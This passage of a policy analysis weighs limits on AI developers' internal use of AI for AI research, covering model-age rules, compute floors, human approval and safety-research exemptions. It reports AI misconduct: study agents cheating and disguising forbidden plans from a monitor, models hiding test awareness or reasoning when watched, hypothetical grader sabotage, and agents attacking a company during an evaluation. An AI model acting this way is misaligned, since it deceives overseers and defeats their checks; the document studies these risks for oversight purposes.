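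Once B is finished, it can grade answers and write tasks for model C. Clymer and colleagues call this kind of process "recursive learning", in which a model generates training data, learns from it and gets better at generating more, without anyone having to invent a new algorithm. They consider it speculative that this would lead to rapid improvement. If it did, the loop would still be possible under the loose reading.

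A more workable rule would exempt the model in training and apply the age limit to every other model that contributes to the run. An old grader would matter little in coding, because a program can check whether code passes its tests. Contracts have no such test, so a weaker grader would reward more bad answers. Limiting the age of graders would therefore slow progress more in law than in coding, although coding is much more useful for AI research. Limiting the age of models that write practice tasks would affect coding more.

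### Ways around a rule

The AI Futures Project identifies several ways to evade its own proposals. One is for a developer to have its best model generate a large stock of practice tasks and worked solutions before a pause starts, then use them when training resumes. A developer that doubled its usual output for six months would have an extra six months' supply. The project includes no condition to prevent this. Under a model-age rule, the advantage is temporary, because after nine months the developer could use the model that made the data anyway.

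After a rule takes effect, a developer could still get training data from outside. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, of which the compute floors allow at most 5 for making models more capable. An outside firm buys 10 of the units reserved for customers, uses them to run the developer's model on practice tasks, grades the attempts and sells the best ones back to the developer. Officially, the developer has served a customer, but the compute used for its capability work has in effect tripled, from 5 units to 15.

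The developer might not even need the outside firm. Customers bring real tasks, and the developer can record the model's answers and train the next model on them.

The AI Futures Project's conditions against buying AI-generated data and training on customer data are meant to close these two routes. The second condition also covers anything else that developers retain from serving customers. The project thinks that, if the penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify how companies use their compute.

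A ban on buying AI-generated data would be hard to apply, and less clear than a ban on using customer data for training, because people who write training data may use AI too. If a contractor drafts an exam question with a chatbot and then corrects it, the question is partly AI-generated. Banning all such material could leave developers with little to buy, while allowing it could let a data firm pass off AI output as human work after a few human edits.

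The project attaches these conditions only to the compute floors, but a model-age rule would need them too. Otherwise a developer could sell its newest model immediately and train the next one on its answers to customers. Safety research makes it harder to keep records of customers' use away from training. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, guards would take some of these records to the research data centres for safety researchers to study, and the same data centres would train new models.

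Auditors would have to classify this activity from records of what each model did and what each computing job was for. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice. Chan and colleagues point out that people and AI often produce work together, so developers may need to label which parts came from AI. Under *AI 2040*, AI systems that do AI research would have to run in the research data centres, which would log their activity. Other data centres would run only approved models for customers. This separation would make classification easier, but a researcher could still ask a commercial model for a training idea and use the answer in a research data centre.

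### What a person's approval is worth

Clymer and colleagues say that the criteria for meaningful approval under the Beijing red line "remain unclear". These criteria are hard to set because people often cannot fully check what they approve.

In the example of the AI grader, nobody could check all eight million scores. A person might approve the plan for the run and the scoring guide, then check 1,000 scores at random. If 50 were wrong, the grader's error rate would probably be between 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. A check like this is good enough to judge the grader's general accuracy, but it is unlikely to catch rare sabotage. If A deliberately gave a false score to one answer in 10,000, about 800 false scores would go into training, and the random check would have about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them.

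Checking code is also slow. If research agents propose 200 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, one person can review 24 in eight hours. The developer would have to hire nine reviewers, accept changes nobody had read, or let another AI do most of the reading. Clymer and colleagues oppose relying on AI to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust the AI. By that standard, having a person sign off on an AI reviewer's summary would usually not be enough.

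Chan and colleagues explain why human review of AI agents' work could get worse as automation increases. Agents produce more work in a day, companies may employ fewer researchers to check it, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge that helps them notice errors. But agents also leave detailed logs, and AI tools can help people search them. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effects will be stronger.

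Some of the proposed measures could make a legal requirement for approval more precise. A developer could list which actions its agents may take with each level of human review. It could also instruct a model to attempt sabotage in a copy of the research environment, and count how often its oversight system catches the attempts. A regulator could then require a minimum detection rate, such as 95 per cent, before accepting the company's approvals. Such a test would be better than counting signatures, though it would cover only the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought to try.

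Requiring people to understand each step would limit research to the speed at which they could follow it, which might slow takeoff a great deal. Requiring only a person's consent at the start of each project would slow it very little.

### Should safety research be exempt?

Even a strict rule has to exempt some testing, because nobody can test a new model without running it. There is also a case for exempting safety research more generally, because taking AI away from both safety and capability research could leave safety researchers with too little time or help. That could happen even if AI speeds up safety research less than capability research, which Chan and colleagues suggest may be the case because progress on safety is harder to measure. Their definition of AI research includes work on safety and security, so a legislature that used it would have to write the exemption explicitly.

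Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because the same work can serve both. One AI model could grade another's answers for honesty, which sounds like safety research, or for accuracy, which sounds like capability research. But a model that makes fewer false claims is also a better research assistant, so a company could describe much of its training work as safety research and be partly right.

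Exempting safety research could also create new dangers, because developers could then use their newest and least understood models for the work where sabotage might matter most. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems that evaluate other AI systems might fail to report harmful behaviour.

The AI Futures Project's publication requirement would substitute for separating the two kinds of research, since auditors could mostly check whether a company had published its work. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and produces a training method worth $30 million to its developer as long as rivals don't have it. The developer gains $20 million by keeping the method secret. If it must publish, rivals get the method and most of the $30 million disappears, so the experiment is no longer worth paying for.

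The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which would make nearly all AI research public, gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. A company has less reason to develop such a model if competitors can see and copy the work.

Publishing results reduces the incentive to do capability research, but it does not undo any capability gains. If a real safety project happened to produce a better training method, every developer could use it, including those in countries without the rule. A company with far more chips than its rivals might also benefit most from a method that everyone had.

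Alternatively, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could verify that the safety share was going to safety research and estimate how much a company would gain by using the resulting insights in its frontier models. Regulators would adjust the required share accordingly. This would keep sensitive methods private, but auditors would again have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid. The project also suggests that, under a model-age rule, a government could require a published safety share and ban AI safety research on the rest of a company's compute, so that nobody could use the exemption in secret.

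Exact definitions would matter less if developers published all their research. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member argues that outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could then object whenever a developer broke the spirit of a vague rule. The writer expects governments to settle for something more limited, built on outside audits, which METR's experience suggests would be much harder. To assess risks at several companies, METR's staff had to choose their questions in advance and tie each one clearly to a danger. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

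## What would a limit on internal use do for safety and for the balance of power?

A limit on internal research use would give people more time to study each model before it helps build the next one. It would probably also slow capability research more than safety research, because capability research is easier to automate. It would do little to stop people from misusing released models, and it would narrow the gap between companies only if rivals could use the leader's models.

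### Can people keep up with the research?

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of automated researchers grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, the fraction people could read would fall to about a millionth within four years.

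The number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic already had about 30,000 running in August. The speed is more doubtful, because 1,000 tokens a second for a single user was a breakthrough when the chip maker Nvidia announced it in 2025. At 50 tokens a second, the thousand readers could still cover only one five-hundredth of the text.

Overseers may only need good summaries, since the head of a large laboratory doesn't read everything the staff write either. Lermen answers that other AI systems would have to write those summaries, and that building a trustworthy AI overseer is itself an unsolved part of safety research. People also tend to stop checking once the first few results turn out to be right. Automated researchers trying to make models more efficient might also build ones that no longer reason in readable words, which would remove one of the main ways to monitor them.

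A cap on research inference would do surprisingly little to make the volume of output manageable. If it removed 90 per cent of Lermen's agents, people could read a thousandth of the output instead of a ten-thousandth. A model-age rule wouldn't reduce the volume at all, since a company could run just as many copies of an older model, but it would give people nine months to learn how that model fails before they had to rely on its research. That extra time seems a better argument for a limit than any reduction in volume.

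Nine months of study might still miss the important failures. Lermen cites an Anthropic evaluation of the model Mythos. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29 per cent of transcripts, but it said so in only about 1 per cent. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more testing may add false confidence. Records of real use by customers would be more informative, but few would involve designing the model's successor.

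### When models could shape their successors

The AI Futures Project also expects a model-age rule to delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research and give the next model their own goals. If someone discovered during the nine-month wait that a model had a hidden goal, the company could keep that model out of research altogether.

The rule delays this danger but doesn't remove it, because if nobody catches a model during the wait, it can still do the damage afterward. An exemption for safety research would also let the newest models influence their successors sooner.

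A limit on using AI for AI research would not cover some dangerous internal uses. The OpenAI agents that attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cyber evaluation, according to METR. Developers would still have to run such tests under nearly all the proposed limits.

### If the public gets the model first

Today a developer's staff usually have a new model before anyone else does. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to estimate that the company's best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of its best public one on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index between late February and late September 2026. If that index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, the lead is about three and a half months of progress at 17 points a year.

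A model-age rule could reverse this gap. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos inside the company by late February and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June. If the February version had just finished training, a nine-month rule would have barred its use in AI research until late November, more than five months after the public got a similar model. During that time, outsiders could have found weaknesses in the public model, and governments could have seen what kind of system would soon be used for AI research.

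However, the rule wouldn't require companies to release their models. A company could train a model, keep it secret for nine months and then use it for research. Brinton would prevent this by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. He accepts that this would not slow progress enough by itself, but thinks it would make an intelligence explosion visible and cost the companies little revenue.

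Brinton's rule would also give developers a reason to release dangerous models sooner. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic couldn't use the new model for research during each month of that delay. A model-age rule is better in this respect, because the nine months pass whether or not the company releases the model.

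### What happens to safety research

AI also does safety research, so a limit that didn't exempt this work would slow it too. The best evidence of what might be lost comes from an August 2026 study at Anthropic by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattering the user and revealing private information, in small open models.

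Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. A separate monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluation also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

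The agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the problem. Their best methods also improved scores on an unseen benchmark and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20 per cent, according to Anthropic.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks from those two numbers. The agents' best method for deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The 28 researchers in the study had up to eight hours each to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The study still shows that agents can do a lot of useful safety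 work for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to a researcher.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could make a stronger one safer. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. It is unclear whether researchers could make do with much older models, because Sonnet 5 was only 2 points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models improve by 17 points a year, a nine-month-old model would be about 13 points behind, and nobody seems to have tested whether a gap that large would matter.

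The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted a method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which made this easier to catch than it might be in future.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that success on problems like these will carry over to the safety questions that matter most. Benchmarks can measure whether a small model lies under pressure, but researchers must rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a much more capable model would turn against people once it had the chance. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and AI systems that learn from human approval may make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

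Many pieces of evidence may also share one mistake. Suppose ten tests each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If copies of the same model designed all ten tests and share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 30 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated safety research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

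So a limit might prevent some bad safety research along with the good. Whether it helps safety overall depends mainly on whether AI speeds up safety research or capability research more. Lermen expects capability research to speed up more, because clear scores make its progress easier to check. Chen and colleagues also worry that safety will improve more slowly, because the hardest failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

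In the invented example below, people working without AI would need four years to reach a dangerous level of capability, and AI makes capability research four times as fast. The last two columns show how much safety research is done by the time capability reaches that level, measured in years of work without AI.

| Policy | Years until the dangerous level | Safety research if AI makes it twice as fast | Safety research if AI makes it eight times as fast |
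|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Ban on AI in all research | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ban that exempts safety research | 4 | 8 | 32 |

If capability research benefits more from AI than safety research does, even a ban on internal use with no exemption for safety research means that more safety research gets done before AI reaches the dangerous level. If safety research benefits more, the same ban means that less gets done. An exemption helps in both cases, provided that companies can't use it for capability research. The example leaves out that some safety work is only possible once the more capable models exist.

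### Misuse and delayed benefits

A limit on developers' internal use of AI for AI research would not stop anyone from using a released model to attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon. The Institute for Progress notes that existing models can design working viral genomes and are significantly better than human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Preventing such misuse requires checks before release, monitoring of customers and stronger defences.

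Slower progress would help indirectly by giving defenders more time. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept such models from the public until June, partly because they were so good at getting around cyber defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). If research automation produced a jump like that every week, as the Institute for Progress fears in the worst case, defenders could not finish preparing for one model before the next arrived.

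Moving compute from research to customers could also make misuse easier or harder. A company with more capacity to sell might accept riskier customers, but it could also spend some of the compute on checking requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative reallocation. Customers' share of compute rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for classifiers that screen for misuse rises from 4 to 11 per cent, so screening would grow slightly faster than the use it has to cover.

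For everyone else, a limit would delay the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines and economic growth. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. That is true, but some discoveries may need models that don't exist yet, and a patient who dies during the delay can't benefit from a later cure.

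Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a fast takeoff would be. If the benefits would last a century, postponing them by a year would lose about 1 per cent of the total. By this simple estimate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller than that should oppose the delay, and someone who cares mainly about people who are ill now might oppose it too.

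### Who would gain power

People fear a private lead because it could give one company far better AI than everyone else. The Institute for Progress thinks such a company might gain great economic power, or a decisive advantage in cyber operations or persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative. A hidden gain in power like this is also one of Stix and colleagues' two main concerns.

Howard drew the opposite lesson from Anthropic's conduct in June. In the thread that Willison reproduces, he argues that a leader that uses its own top model while restricting others worsens the imbalance of power. In a similar criticism quoted by Fortune, Dean Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use talk of AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

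Anthropic defended its restrictions by saying that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up, and that the restrictions didn't affect most coding and machine-learning work. That defence gives a reason to restrict some outsiders, but it doesn't address Howard's point about what Anthropic lets its own staff do. The 14-day wait that the company adopted in November is a small concession to that point.

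A rule that made every developer wait nine months before using a new model for AI research would not by itself narrow the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in May. Without the rule, the leader's researchers have a better assistant for four months. With it, the leader could use its model from October and the rival could use its own from the following February, so the four-month advantage would remain. It would disappear only if the rival could buy the leader's model and use it for research in October too.

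Current contracts often forbid customers from using a model to build competing AI systems. Anthropic's terms of service include this restriction, and the company calls it standard in the industry, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A government that wanted a model-age rule to narrow the gap between the leader and its competitors would therefore have to override such terms, or at least stop the leader from refusing to sell to competitors.

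Compute floors would preserve the leader's advantage in chips. If one company has ten times as much compute as another and both may use up to 5 per cent of it for capability research, the larger company can still use ten times as much for that research. Its advantage would shrink somewhat if it had to publish its safety research, since smaller companies could use the results.

A limit on internal use that binds only frontier companies slows them while leaving start-ups free to catch up. A start-up has to pay for its own auditors and lawyers only when it reaches the frontier. But followers also have less to copy when the leader slows down, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues about Chinese developers. Some critics expect any such limit to favour the largest companies. Freedom Bunker reports the complaint of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up,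 that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

None of these rules would limit what a leading developer does with its best model outside AI research. The developer could still use it to trade, plan business strategy or look for weaknesses in other organisations' software. Releasing models to the public earlier would reduce the developer's advantage in these areas more than banning their use in research would.

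Governments could abuse a limit too. Le Pogam complains that Amodei's plan has no safeguards against the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. The AI Futures Project considers fixed compute shares less open to such abuse than risk assessments, because every company faces the same percentage and secret favours are easier to expose.

### When time is worth most

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and people have more capable AI to help with safety research and governing. Limiting internal use to a constant share of compute adds most of the time early, because it stretches every stage and the early stages are the longest.

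The next table illustrates this with invented stages of an 18-month takeoff. The compute-share limit doubles the length of each stage, for a total of 36 months. The risk-based limit also extends the takeoff to 36 months, but lets developers move quickly while the danger is low.

| Stage | No limit | Constant compute share | Risk-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 months | 24 months | 14 months |
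| Middle | 5 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| Late | 1 month | 2 months | 14 months |

The constant share gains 12 months in the early stage and only one month in the last. The risk-based limit gains 13 months in the last stage, but only if the assessors know how dangerous each model is. Aviation regulators can check a safety standard against the record of past flights, but nobody has a comparable record for AI takeovers, so the assessors would have to rely on judgement.

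OpenAI's Astra shows how hard that judgement could be. Rodriguez reports that the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A risk-based rule would need to specify what happens when assessors don't know. Treating uncertainty as danger might stop nearly all frontier research, but otherwise a model that hid its abilities could pass.

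OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits that would stay in force until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would at least have to stay within the limits while it was uncertain whether that milestone had been reached. He hasn't said what the initial limit should be.

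Time gained early is also useful because companies can improve their security, and auditors and officials can get some practice. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

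### The case for waiting

The Institute for Progress would hold off on a limit until the risk reaches a severe threshold, because a slowdown has real downsides and the danger is still uncertain. Even fully automated AI research might improve AI mainly in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Waiting can also help people who disagree about takeoff agree on a policy. People who expect no explosion can accept a limit that begins only if one starts, because they don't expect it to apply. The same limit gives those who do expect an explosion a commitment in advance, which is better than a hurried response.

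Part of the institute's case is already out of date. It noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. But in November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. This shows that public tests can miss an acceleration for months, though it doesn't prove that the risk is severe enough to justify a limit now.

The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a threshold, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. If takeoff lasts 18 months and officials need six to confirm the threshold and enforce the limit, a third of takeoff will be over before the limit takes effect. A government might also change its mind before then.

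A plan to wait therefore depends on early warning, which current law does not provide. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's attack. A bill introduced in Congress in June, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models with a demonstrated ability to materially accelerate AI research. The institute supports such reporting now, though it does not think current automation justifies a limit.
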